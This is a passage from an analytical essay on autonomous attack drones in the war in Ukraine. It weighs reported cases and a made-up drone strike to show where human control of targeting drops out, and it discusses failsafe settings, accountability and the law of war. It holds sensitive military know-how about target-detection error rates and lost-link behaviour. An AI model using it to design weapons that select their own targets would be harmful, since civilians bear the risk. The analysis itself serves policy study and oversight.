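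Fedorov's statement does not confirm the test near Chasiv Yar, but it makes such a test more believable. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Fedorov's statement is consistent with that position, since a trial is not yet fielding. According to the journal, Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that rule would ban the lock-on systems that Ukrainian pilots already use.

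### Russia's V2U

Claims about Russia's V2U drone are based on captured wreckage, which is better evidence than a developer's recollection. The V2U carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive and flies 40 to 60 kilometres. According to CSIS, drones that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, so an operator could have stayed in contact for part of the flight. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. They had a commercial Nvidia computer that reportedly ran a trained detector that searched the camera picture for vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

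The later drones had no means of communication, so nobody could have steered or recalled them. They still may not have chosen their own targets, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need a modem, and the computer could have helped with navigation. The detector is stronger evidence that they chose targets themselves, because a drone doesn't need to recognise people to navigate.

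CSIS also relies on how the drones behaved. In a reported attack in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group. But the attack came before the June and July recoveries, and V2Us still carried modems at the time, so an operator might have redirected them. The drones may also coordinate by recognising painted marks on each other's wings, but CSIS calls this an inference.

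CSIS concludes that Russia "has likely fielded" a fully autonomous system and keeps developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists and intelligence officers supplied much of the evidence, and Ukraine benefits from showing that Russia uses indiscriminate weapons containing Western chips. Still, a series of wrecks with changing components is harder to fake than an account of a test.

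### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, in which Ukrainian officials and drone experts said that a Molniya drone without a pilot had caused the deaths. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia, but that buyers can find it on resale markets.

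The evidence in this case is stronger than in the earlier ones because the computer's memory was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts could view the stored pictures of terrain that the drone used to stay on course. They said the code also showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks an object there, such as a propane tank.

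If they are right, people chose the petrol station and the computer chose which part of it to hit. In that case, the phrase "fully autonomous", used in many headlines, overstates the computer's role. Under the Pentagon's definitions, one could argue that an operator had already selected the target. That argument would not apply if the operator had given the drone only a district and left it to find a petrol station.

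CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, so the deaths do not show that the detector made a mistake. A pilot might have avoided the wall, but would still have been flying an explosive drone to a petrol station. The people who sent it there endangered civilians whichever tank it picked.

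The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, according to Meduza, though reporters photographed Nvidia computers in two other drones. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's study of Ukrainian drones, told the Times that the chips were the best evidence yet that Russia was experimenting with AI. This is a more cautious claim than saying that Russia has a finished weapon.

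The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports the first civilian deaths from such a drone that Ukraine has documented. CSIS had already reported civilian casualties from the V2U. Both reports may be correct, because casualties include the wounded, but there may also have been earlier deaths that Ukraine did not document.

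### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest with the V2U. This appears to conflict with Kokhanovskyy's claim. It also conflicts with CSIS's later statement in the same paper that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

The conflict between CSIS and Kokhanovskyy is mostly about definitions. CSIS defines end-to-end autonomy as a drone receiving a goal from people, then planning its own route, navigating without satellites, finding and identifying the target, and choosing how to strike it. Kokhanovskyy's drones fell short of that standard because they flew to an area that people had programmed and attacked whatever they found there. A single test with ten drones also does not count as fielding.

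The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that it can select and engage targets once someone has activated it. The ten drones would meet that definition if the story is true, and so would the V2U if the Ukrainian analysis is right. CSIS's judgement is therefore no evidence against the Ukrainian claim, and both could be true. The apparent contradiction within CSIS's paper may also arise because one passage uses a stricter meaning of autonomy than the other, but CSIS does not explain it.

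The stricter standard can also be falsely reassuring, because a drone that attacks everything in an area needs much less AI than one that can plan a mission and recognise a field hospital. An army can let a drone choose its victims long before it has one that meets CSIS's description.

These claims are harder to compare because sources use the word "autonomous" loosely. CSIS notes that Ukraine has no official definition of an autonomous weapon and that Ukrainian sources often call any uncrewed system autonomous. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people operated by remote control.

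### The Swedish trial

A trial on a test range should produce better evidence than combat, because the organisers know where every object is and can film the attack. In January 2026, a drone in Sweden detected several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports this, summarising Amir's article for the technology site TechRadar. People defined the mission and its limits, and one of them pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

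Scaleout, the company behind the software, had already described a winter trial in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The two accounts differ on several points.

| | TechRadar, as summarised by InternetUA | Scaleout |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | January 2026, at a BAE Systems event in Karlskoga | Karlskoga, at −18°C; published 16 February 2026 |
| Aircraft | BAE Systems ALMA | Airolit S1 |
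| Target | Armoured engineering vehicle | Missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles |
| Connection | Live throughout, with a pilot on standby | No network connection; no operator during the pursuit |
| End of the attack | Dropped an explosive | Pursued the target; no description of an explosion |

The two accounts very probably describe the same event, though possibly not the same flight, since the company, place, season and ranking of targets all match. The two aircraft names could refer to one system and its airframe, and an engineering vehicle could have stood in for a missile launcher, but neither account settles this.

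The disagreement over whether the drone had a link matters most for human control. Scaleout's article opens with a drone deep in the Swedish Arctic with no network. Karlskoga is at about the latitude of Stockholm, about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle, so that opening is at least partly scene-setting. Downing (2026), *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, likewise has "zero external comms" in its headline. If InternetUA's summary is right, the drone had a link but its software did not need it. In that case, the trial showed that a small onboard computer can choose and attack a target, but not what it does when the link breaks. The standby pilot could presumably have stopped the attack until the explosive fell, which would make this an operator-supervised weapon in American terms.

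According to Scaleout, its software scores each detected object using criteria that people set for the mission, then sends the drone toward the object with the highest score. The ranking changes as new objects come into view, so the drone can switch targets in flight without an operator's approval. The person who started the mission therefore knew the criteria but could not know which vehicle the drone would attack.

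Scaleout, which sells this software, reports that the drone processed each picture in about 30 milliseconds and located targets to within one or two metres. It also says that heavy fog made detection harder for its models, but it does not say how many flights failed, how often the software mislabelled objects or whether any civilian vehicles were on the range. According to InternetUA, BAE Systems' press release on the three-day event, which about 20 companies attended, did not mention the strike.

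Shield AI's 75 per cent hit rate needs the same caution because it is the company's own figure. Before comparing it with the Ukrainian rates, a buyer would need to know the number of attempts, the type of target and what counted as a hit. In a 2024 combat demonstration described by CSIS, the American company's best-known aircraft in Ukraine, the V-BAT, flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back its coordinates. A rocket launcher then carried out the strike. The demonstration is evidence that the V-BAT can navigate and communicate under jamming, but it does not show how often a drone without a link hits its target.

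### What the records leave out

The public evidence is a poor basis for judging whether Ukrainian or Russian drones work better. Most of what outsiders know about Ukrainian systems comes from officials and companies with successes to report, while information about Russian systems comes largely from wreckage. A drone that works properly destroys much of its own computer. Meduza reports that some of the Russian AI drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact, which is why investigators could study them.

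None of these sources reports how often drones hit the wrong target. The Ukrainian success rates do not show what happened to the 20 to 30 per cent of guided drones that failed, and a drone that misses a tank may land in an empty field or hit a house. Recognition software adds another risk when it chooses targets. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that CSIS describes, can identify infantry, tanks, artillery, and civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers in Ukraine often drive civilian cars, so identifying one is useful to a pilot who can then look for a uniform or a weapon, but it is not enough to justify an attack.

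There are too few known cases to fill this gap. Even if all ten drones near Chasiv Yar hit legitimate military targets, which nobody has shown, drones with a true error rate of 26 per cent would match that record about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 independent attacks without a mistake, in conditions like those of the war. One successful strike on a Swedish range provides almost no evidence about this rate.

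A drone without a link also leaves less evidence. With a piloted drone, investigators can ask for the video and question whoever was watching it. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous drones may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from Ukraine's tests in Crimea. If those drones sent back no video, the people who launched them may not know whether anyone died.

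## Where can the human decision drop out?

The combat record is too sparse to show at which step people most often lose control of an attack. An invented strike is easier to examine because its facts are complete. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

An operator at a command post reviews 40 suggested targets in an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each. At 12:00 the operator approves one of them, a truck that software has labelled as military. At 12:12 a crew launches an attack drone 40 kilometres from the target area. The drone flies at 30 metres a second, so it needs about 22 minutes to arrive. At 12:34, as it reaches the area, jamming cuts the link. If the approved truck has been moving at 40 kilometres an hour, it could now be 23 kilometres from where it was at noon (40 × 34 ÷ 60 ≈ 23). At 12:36 the drone hits a truck. This example is simplified so that one operator both approves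 the target and supervises the drone, but in a real unit several people would share this work.

| Time | Event | What the operator knows | What the operator can judge | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Approves the truck | A picture, a label and a score | Whether the picture fits the label | The whole attack |
| 12:12 | The crew launches the drone | The same, now 12 minutes older | Whether any new report changes the case | The attack, by recalling the drone |
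| 12:30 | The drone nears the area | Whatever its live video shows, if the operator is watching | Whether the approved truck is there | The attack, by radio |
| 12:34 | Jamming cuts the link | The last picture | Whether that picture justified going on | Nothing |
| 12:36 | The drone hits a truck | Nothing, until someone films the site | Nothing | Nothing |

The link worked until 12:34, so the operator could have stopped the attack at any time before then. But an operator who spends 90 seconds on each target would have gone through another 22 suggestions after noon and probably would not have looked at the drone's video. If so, the last human decision in this strike came at 12:00.

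People can lose control of an autonomous drone strike in six ways. They can approve a machine's reading of the evidence without being able to check that reading, approve a category or an area instead of one object, or rely on an approval that is out of date. The drone can pick a new target after it loses sight of the original one. The operator can lose the ability to abort the strike or have too many drones to watch.

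### Approving the machine's reading

In 90 seconds, the operator can see that the picture shows a green truck. It takes longer to check the evidence that the truck is a target, such as the intercepted call that tied it to an artillery unit, the age of the photograph, or whether a second sensor saw the same vehicle. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking all 40 suggestions would take almost seven hours. With only 90 seconds for each, the operator is allowed to reject any suggestion but has little basis for choosing which to reject.

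Suppose that four of the 40 suggestions are wrong, matching the 10 per cent error rate Israeli officers gave for Lavender. An operator who approves everything passes all four, and one who rejects ten suggestions at random still passes three of the wrong ones on average. Being stricter doesn't help much without better information, and automation bias makes people more likely to approve anyway.

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, describes a real system on this scale. The Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera video. Reviewing them all would take about eight people working 40-hour weeks at 90 seconds per asset, or 50 people at ten minutes per asset. Ukrainian officials stress that Avengers filters information and does not replace human judgement. The article warns that exhausted staff may rubber-stamp its suggestions,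 but gives no figures for how often they reject one.

Some targets need less than ten minutes. An operator may recognise a tank firing from a treeline in seconds, while a truck is harder to identify because soldiers and farmers may drive the same model. An army can also give operators more time per target by employing 50 reviewers or setting its software to suggest fewer targets. The operator's lack of time therefore results partly from a staffing decision, and the person who made it may never see a target.

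### One truck or any truck

An order to attack the truck at a crossroads and an order to attack trucks near that crossroads can produce the same mission file, with a location, a radius and a target category. The operator may believe they approved an attack on one vehicle when the drone's instructions fit several.

UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, which draws on a briefing by the manufacturer, describes how the German company's HX-2 drone attacks a target. The drone receives a report with the target's coordinates and a description, such as a main battle tank in position, then flies to the area and looks for it. Once an operator confirms that it has found the right target, the drone attacks on its own. The confirmation matters because the description could also fit another tank nearby. If the link fails before the operator confirms, the drone has only the description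 to identify the target.

The Pentagon directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not count a general class of targets as a group selected by an operator. By that standard, an operator who approves "military trucks within five kilometres" has not selected a target group. Just Security applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical drone swarm that arrives to find that the tank formation it was sent to attack has scattered. Letting the drones hunt for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement. If they then attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target would be responsible.

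Approving a category of target can still be a real decision when the person knows what the area contains. A commander who has watched a bay for a week, seen no civilian ships, and then approves an attack on any warship there knows nearly as much as one who approves a ship by name. On a road that farmers use, the same kind of approval leaves the choice of what to attack to the detector.

A case from Libya may show this kind of approval in practice. According to Just Security, a 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. If the analysts are right, any human approval covered at most a category of people and vehicles, and nobody could check whether a particular fighter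 was trying to surrender.

### An approval that goes out of date

By 12:34, the truck could be anywhere within 23 kilometres of where it was at noon, an area of about 1,600 square kilometres, slightly larger than Greater London. This is an upper limit, because the truck would reach the edge only if it drove in a straight line without stopping. A parked truck would still be where the operator saw it.

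The evidence is also older than the approval. If a satellite took the picture at 11:45, the truck has had 49 minutes to move and could be 33 kilometres away, which more than doubles the area where it could be. A log that records only the time of the approval would not show the 15 minutes between the picture and the approval.

Delays of this length are realistic for long-range drones. The HX-2 can fly up to 100 kilometres, and Janes, a defence publisher, cites a speed of 220 kilometres an hour from Helsing's website. At that speed, a flight to its full range would take about 27 minutes, and the truck could travel 18 kilometres in that time. Helsing's confirmation step would update the decision, provided the link still works at the end of the flight.

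A new picture can show where the truck is, but the reasons for attacking it may also have changed. Its crew may have unloaded ammunition at 12:10 and picked up wounded people at 12:25. The truck would look the same from above, so a drone that found it again would identify it correctly but attack it for a reason that no longer applied.

The Pentagon's limits on the time and area of an attack partly address this problem. The original 2012 version of its directive limited only the time. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, reads the addition of a limit on area as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

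If the commander had allowed 15 minutes from approval, the attack would have ended at 12:15, three minutes after launch. With only a two-kilometre radius, the drone would not have chased the truck across the district, but the truck could have left the circle within three minutes of its last sighting, and other trucks could have driven in. An area limit therefore confines the damage to the circle but does not keep the drone to the approved target.

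### When the drone loses sight of the truck

Suppose the operator did watch the video and at 12:33 marked what they believed was the approved truck, and the drone kept that truck continuously in view until impact. When the link failed, the operator could no longer stop the attack, but the drone still hit the target that a person, not the computer, had selected. The attack could still be a mistake, because the operator might have marked the wrong truck or a child might have climbed in at 12:35.

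Now suppose that the truck drives under some trees just after the link fails. When the drone searches for it again, 22 trucks are in view. Two are military, including the approved one, and 20 are civilian. The drone's detector flags 95 per cent of military trucks, but it also flags 5 per cent of civilian trucks by mistake. On average, it will flag:

- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 military trucks
- 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 civilian truck

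About a third of the flagged trucks are therefore civilian (1.0 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.34), even though the detector is 95 per cent accurate.

The operator approved only one of the two military trucks. If the detector's errors are independent and the drone attacks one of the flagged trucks at random, it will hit the approved truck in about 36 of every 100 such searches. It will hit the other military truck in another 36 and a civilian truck in 28, so in nearly two out of three searches it will hit a truck that nobody approved. The civilian share is lower among hits than among flags because a search with several false alarms still ends in one attack.

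Real software would probably attack the truck with the highest score. That should spare some civilian trucks if military ones tend to score higher, but it would not help the drone tell the approved truck from another of the same model.

The result gets worse when the approval is out of date. If the approved truck has left, the detector flags on average 0.95 military trucks and 1.0 civilian truck, so more than half of the flags are false. If both military trucks have left, every flag is false, and the chance that the detector flags at least one of the 20 civilian trucks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A drone that arrives this late would usually find a civilian truck to attack.

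A short gap in tracking is less serious. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres in three seconds, so on an empty road, the truck that comes out from under a bridge is almost certainly the one that went under it. After a minute it could be 670 metres away, and other trucks may have passed. The Pentagon's definitions do not specify how long a gap can last before following a target becomes selecting a new one. In practice, a designer may decide this by choosing how long the drone keeps looking for the target and how close a match it accepts.

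Manufacturers' descriptions can blur this difference. In *HX-2*, Helsing advertises the drone's ability to "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal". The word "re-identify" suggests that someone has already chosen the target. Janes took the company's claims to mean that a drone without a link could search for, identify and engage targets, which might include new ones. Helsing also promises that a human stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Without a signal, that is possible only if people have already made all of those decisions.

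Niklas Köhler, a co-founder of Helsing, has described a possible future version that could attack again if a vehicle's crew hid behind a smokescreen and the smoke then cleared. UAS Vision's account does not mention a second confirmation by the operator. In a field with one tank, the drone would very probably find the same tank again, but on a busy road it could have the same problem as the drone with 22 trucks in view.

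An army can decline to use automatic target recognition. Janes reports a statement that Ukraine would not use this feature on the HX-2, so as to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens.

### What the drone does when the link fails

At 12:35, another drone films people lifting stretchers into the truck approved as a target. The operator now knows more than at noon and has good reason to stop the attack, but the command can't reach the attacking drone. Whether that drone still strikes depends on a setting that someone chose before the flight.

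In TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*, Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout wrote the software for the Swedish trial, says that a drone that loses its link follows a failsafe people approved in advance. Depending on the mission, the usual options are to continue a bounded task, return, hold or land. The options for an attack drone, and what remains of the operator's decision under each, are as follows.

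| Behaviour | What is left of the human decision | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The approval lapses, and a person must decide again before another attack | The drone needs enough battery for the trip, and it carries explosives back toward its own side |
| Wait for the link | The decision is on hold, and a person can still refuse if contact resumes | The battery drains, and the approval gets older |
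| Abort | The approval lapses, and there is no attack | The army may lose the drone and the target, and the drone has to come down somewhere |
| Pursue the chosen target | A person chose the object but can no longer respond to new facts | The drone attacks the truck with the stretchers |
| Search for another target | A person chose at most a category, an area and a time | The drone may hit a truck that nobody approved |

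Hellander's phrase "continue a bounded task" could describe either of the last two behaviours. Both can have firm limits on time and area, but they differ in whether a person or the computer chooses the object. How much human control remains therefore depends on which task the drone continues.

Just Security gives examples of drones pursuing a chosen object and searching for a new one. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link, though operators usually flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could continue without a radio signal and could identify and prioritise targets themselves. This case falls between the two kinds. The drones were less likely to pick a civilian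 target than they would be when searching a public road, because most large objects on a military airfield are likely to be military.

Armies have a strong reason to let drones attack without a link. If an enemy learns that drones always abort when they lose contact, it can protect any vehicle by parking a jammer beside it. Letting a drone continue toward a target that a person has already marked solves much of this problem, because jamming the link no longer protects that vehicle. Letting it search for another target adds attacks that no person has considered individually, so this needs a separate justification.

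The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft and vehicles to make sure that, after losing contact, the system would not select and attack a target unless an authorized person had already selected it. The 2023 version leaves out the sentence that set this requirement.

The omission may matter less than it seems, because a semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one intended to attack only targets an operator has selected. Scharre also points out that under the new text, a weapon with any autonomous mode needs review, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. An attack drone that searches for new targets after losing its link would therefore normally need approval from senior officials. The old version also let senior officials approve such weapons as exceptions. But it had an explicit rule about what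 a semi-autonomous drone must not do when its link fails, which readers of the new version have to infer from the definitions.

Whoever chose the lost-contact setting may have had more influence over what happened at 12:36 than the operator who approved the truck as a target. That person could have been a programmer, a staff officer or a crew member who left the default unchanged. The 2023 directive requires a weapon's controls to show clearly which actions the system will perform. If the operator's screen shows a truck and an "approve" button but not the lost-contact setting, the operator can't know whether the approval covers only that truck or whatever the drone finds later.

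### One person and too many drones

The operator in the invented strike had one drone in the air, but companies promise to let one person command many. Defence Industry Europe's *HX-2* describes swarms of HX-2s under a single operator, and Anduril describes its Altius drones similarly. Little public evidence exists on how many attacks one person can judge at once.

The number of drones matters less than when they arrive. Suppose one operator supervises 12 drones, has 30 seconds to watch each one's final approach, and needs 10 seconds to judge whether the target is right. If the attacks are spread over an hour, the operator has only two minutes of work. If all 12 drones arrive in the same 30 seconds, the operator can judge only three of the attacks.

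Commanders often want attacks to arrive together because this gives defenders less time to react. A jammer can also cut several links at once, when the operator most needs to check what each drone will do next. A test in which drones arrive one by one would not reproduce either situation.

If each of the nine other drones needs the operator's approval to attack, all nine break off or wait. If they attack unless the operator stops them, all nine attack without anyone having judged their targets. A company could describe either arrangement as one person supervising 12 drones.

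The Cipher Brief makes the best case for letting machines act without individual approval when it discusses interceptors. Ukraine's Octopus drone is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without asking a person each time. During a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The argument is much weaker for strikes on trucks. Few civilian objects look and fly like an incoming attack drone, but civilians drive trucks too. An army can also often let a truck go and look for it again later.

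### Who decided?

After the strike, an investigator wants to know why the drone hit that truck. A data centre has the label and the score, the command post has the operator's 12:00 approval, and the ground station has the mission file with the lost-contact setting. An orchestrator may have assigned the target to this drone. But only the drone's computer recorded which trucks it detected after 12:34 and how it selected one, and the explosion probably destroyed that record.

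Hellander explains that a machine running Scaleout's software stores its detections and flight data while it is out of contact and shares them when the link returns. A drone that explodes before reconnecting loses that data.

Different companies may supply the parts of the system and keep separate logs, and their contracts may limit who can read those logs. If the clocks at the ground station and on the drone differ by even two minutes, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the drone chose its target at 12:33, when the operator could still have stopped it, or at 12:35.

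None of the people involved chose the truck that the drone hit, and each can give a truthful account that points to someone else. The analyst passed on a suggestion for others to check, the operator approved a different truck, and the crew loaded the file that headquarters sent. The company that built the detector had disclosed its error rate, and the officer who allowed drones to search after losing contact never saw this target.

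Software updates make the drone's behaviour harder to reconstruct. Hellander describes a system in which separate sites retrain their copies of a model on local data and share the changes. Two drones of the same type could then run different versions and choose different targets from the same group of trucks. He wants armies to be able to establish which model ran on each drone, what produced it, what its limits were and who approved it. His company sells software for managing such models, but an investigator would need this information whoever supplied the software. If a language-model agent also interpreted the commander's orders, as in the systems that Davidovic criticises, the investigator would have to reconstruct that interpretation too.

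The 2023 directive requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. Scharre notes that this requirement was new and links it to the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. Even if personnel can audit a model, a record of a particular attack may not survive. An investigator could rerun the model in a laboratory, but could not test it on the same 22 trucks without the drone's pictures.

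Complete records might confirm that no person chose the truck. They could still identify the people who can answer for allowing the drone to search for another target, accepting a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on a road full of civilian trucks, and expecting one operator to review 40 targets an hour.

### The nearest human takes the blame

If most of the evidence is missing, the investigator still has the operator's approval, with a name and time attached, and could easily conclude that a careless operator approved the strike in 90 seconds. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people wrongly assign responsibility to a person who had little control over an automated system. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

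Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, and a misleading reading from another tank led the operators to believe there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

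Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found deeper problems, but also wrote that without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators had made serious mistakes, but designers had built a control room that misled them, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters and saved money on testing valves. Elish objects to accounts that blame only the operators.

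The drone operator is in a weaker position than the people at Three Mile Island, who had working controls throughout the accident. After 12:34, the operator could not affect the drone. The operator's presence may make the system look safer than it is, because officials can point to a human in the loop before the strike and to human error afterward.

Elish studied a few well-known civilian accidents and did not measure how often this happens. Armies may instead blame the software, or nobody. Even an accurate finding of human error can leave open who made the error. When officials said that human error had probably caused the strike on the school in Minab, they could have meant whoever kept an outdated record, whoever skipped the check or whoever approved the target.

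The idea of a moral crumple zone should not excuse every operator. Someone who had ten minutes and a clear picture, and approved the truck without looking, deserves blame. It is fairer to judge people by what they knew, could assess and could stop at each moment than by whose name is on the approval. By that test, the operator in the invented strike is responsible for approving the truck at noon on weak evidence, though less so if a superior dictated how quickly they had to decide. Those who allowed the drone to search for another target are responsible for its choice at 12:36, as is any commander who sent it to that road knowing it had that permission.

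## Does approval before launch count as human control?

In the hypothetical strike, the operator approved an attack on a truck at noon. The drone hit a truck at 12:36, two minutes after the operator lost the ability to stop it. Whether a human controlled that attack depends partly on whether approval still counts as control once nobody can withdraw it.

### Shells and homing missiles

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back. A 155-millimetre artillery shell takes roughly a minute to fly 20 kilometres. During that minute the crew has no view from the shell and can't steer or stop it, even if a family walks into the impact area. Armies and courts still treat the shelling as the act of the people who ordered and fired it. A homing missile corrects its own course in flight, but a soldier still chooses the tank it is locked onto.

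These weapons provide the best argument for counting early approval as control. If control required the power to stop an attack until impact, nobody would control a rifle shot. On this view, a person has enough control if they know what the weapon will do, have good reason to attack the target and choose to release the weapon.

A decision made before launch can also be better than one made just before impact. Staff at a command post can compare several sensors, consult a military lawyer and wait for better information. An FPV pilot in the last seconds may have a flickering image and no time to consult anyone. If the link works, an army can approve a strike before launch and still have the pilot decide again before impact.

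Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 drone is made, defended early approval at talks in Geneva on 4 September 2026. According to an automated United Nations speech-recognition transcript, its delegate said that references to control in the group's text do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

### Flight time, search area and choice

The comparison with shells and missiles holds for some drones but not others. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in the minute that a shell is in the air. The drone in the invented strike flew for 24 minutes, long enough for the truck to cover 16 kilometres.

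A long flight matters less when the target can't move. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour needs an hour to reach a bunker 800 kilometres away, and the bunker will still be there. Records about a fixed building can also be wrong, as they were for the school in Minab, but that error was probably years old, so an extra hour of flight would have made little difference.

The larger the search area, the more objects other than the target the drone could hit. Suppose a district has two civilian trucks per square kilometre, and the drone's detector mistakes 5 per cent of them for military trucks. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers 0.13 square kilometres and contains, on average, 0.25 civilian trucks, so the detector would raise a false alarm in about one search in 80. A circle with a radius of two kilometres covers 12.6 square kilometres and contains about 25 civilian trucks,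 so the detector would raise, on average, more than one false alarm per search, a hundred times as many as with the smaller circle.

A shell can also miss its aim point, but its crew knows roughly how far it is likely to stray, and the shell will not change course if a similar truck drives past.

How a drone compares with a missile depends most on whether a person or the weapon picks the target. A drone that follows a truck the pilot has marked works like a locked-on missile. A drone that searches for any military truck is closer to an anti-radiation missile, which finds a radar after launch. That missile can home only on something transmitting like a radar. Airports and civilian ships have radars too, but far more civilian objects resemble a military truck than resemble a military radar.

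| Weapon | Time after the last human decision | Where it can look for a target | What settles which object it hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell fired 20 km | About a minute | Nowhere; it falls near the aim point | The crew's aim |
| Anti-tank missile locked on before launch | Usually under a minute | Only around the chosen tank | The soldier's choice |
| Cruise missile with stored coordinates | Up to several hours | Nowhere; it flies to a place | The coordinates people supplied |
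| Drone following a marked truck without a link | Seconds to half a minute | Only around the marked truck | The pilot's choice, if the tracker keeps hold |
| Drone searching for a category without a link | Minutes to hours | The area its crew set | The detector |
| Anti-personnel mine | Up to decades | The spot where it lies | Whoever steps on it |

Anti-personnel mines are the best counterexample to the argument from shells. A soldier who lays a mine also makes a decision, knows what the weapon will do and may have a good military reason. More than 150 states have nevertheless banned these mines, so they do not accept that an earlier human decision is always enough. Mines can kill farmers decades after a war, while a drone's battery runs down within hours. But during those hours, a drone that searches for people is like a mine in that nobody has decided which person it will kill.

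### Facts that change after approval

The case against early approval rests on international humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the relevant duties most fully. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, though they accept that some of the same basic duties bind them.

Distinction requires armies to attack only fighters and military objectives. Under the Protocol, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use, but attacking it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object can therefore lose this status between approval and impact. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes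 the Geneva Conventions, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A person can gain protection even faster, since an army may not attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and either can change. The truck might have been carrying ammunition along an empty road at noon but standing empty beside a queue outside a clinic by 12:36. A detector could count the people in the queue, but it couldn't detect that the ammunition was gone and that the attack had therefore lost most of its military value.

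Precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. Armies must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If this second duty is read narrowly, an army could escape it by not watching the target. Nobody could see the truck after 12:34, so nobody could have noticed a reason to call off the attack.

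The duty to choose weapons carefully partly closes this loophole. If the target is within ten kilometres and the unit has a fibre-optic drone that could do the job, its commander needs a reason for sending a drone that nobody can stop. But the duty covers only what is feasible, so a commander who has no fibre-optic drones, or whose target is 40 kilometres away, can more easily justify that choice. Delaying or cancelling the attack may also be feasible.

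### Acting on forecasts

Defenders of early approval reply that anyone who orders an attack must predict what will be at the target when the weapon arrives. The legal test is whether that prediction was reasonable. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied a similar standard in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had devastated northern Norway for fear of a Soviet pursuit that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time.

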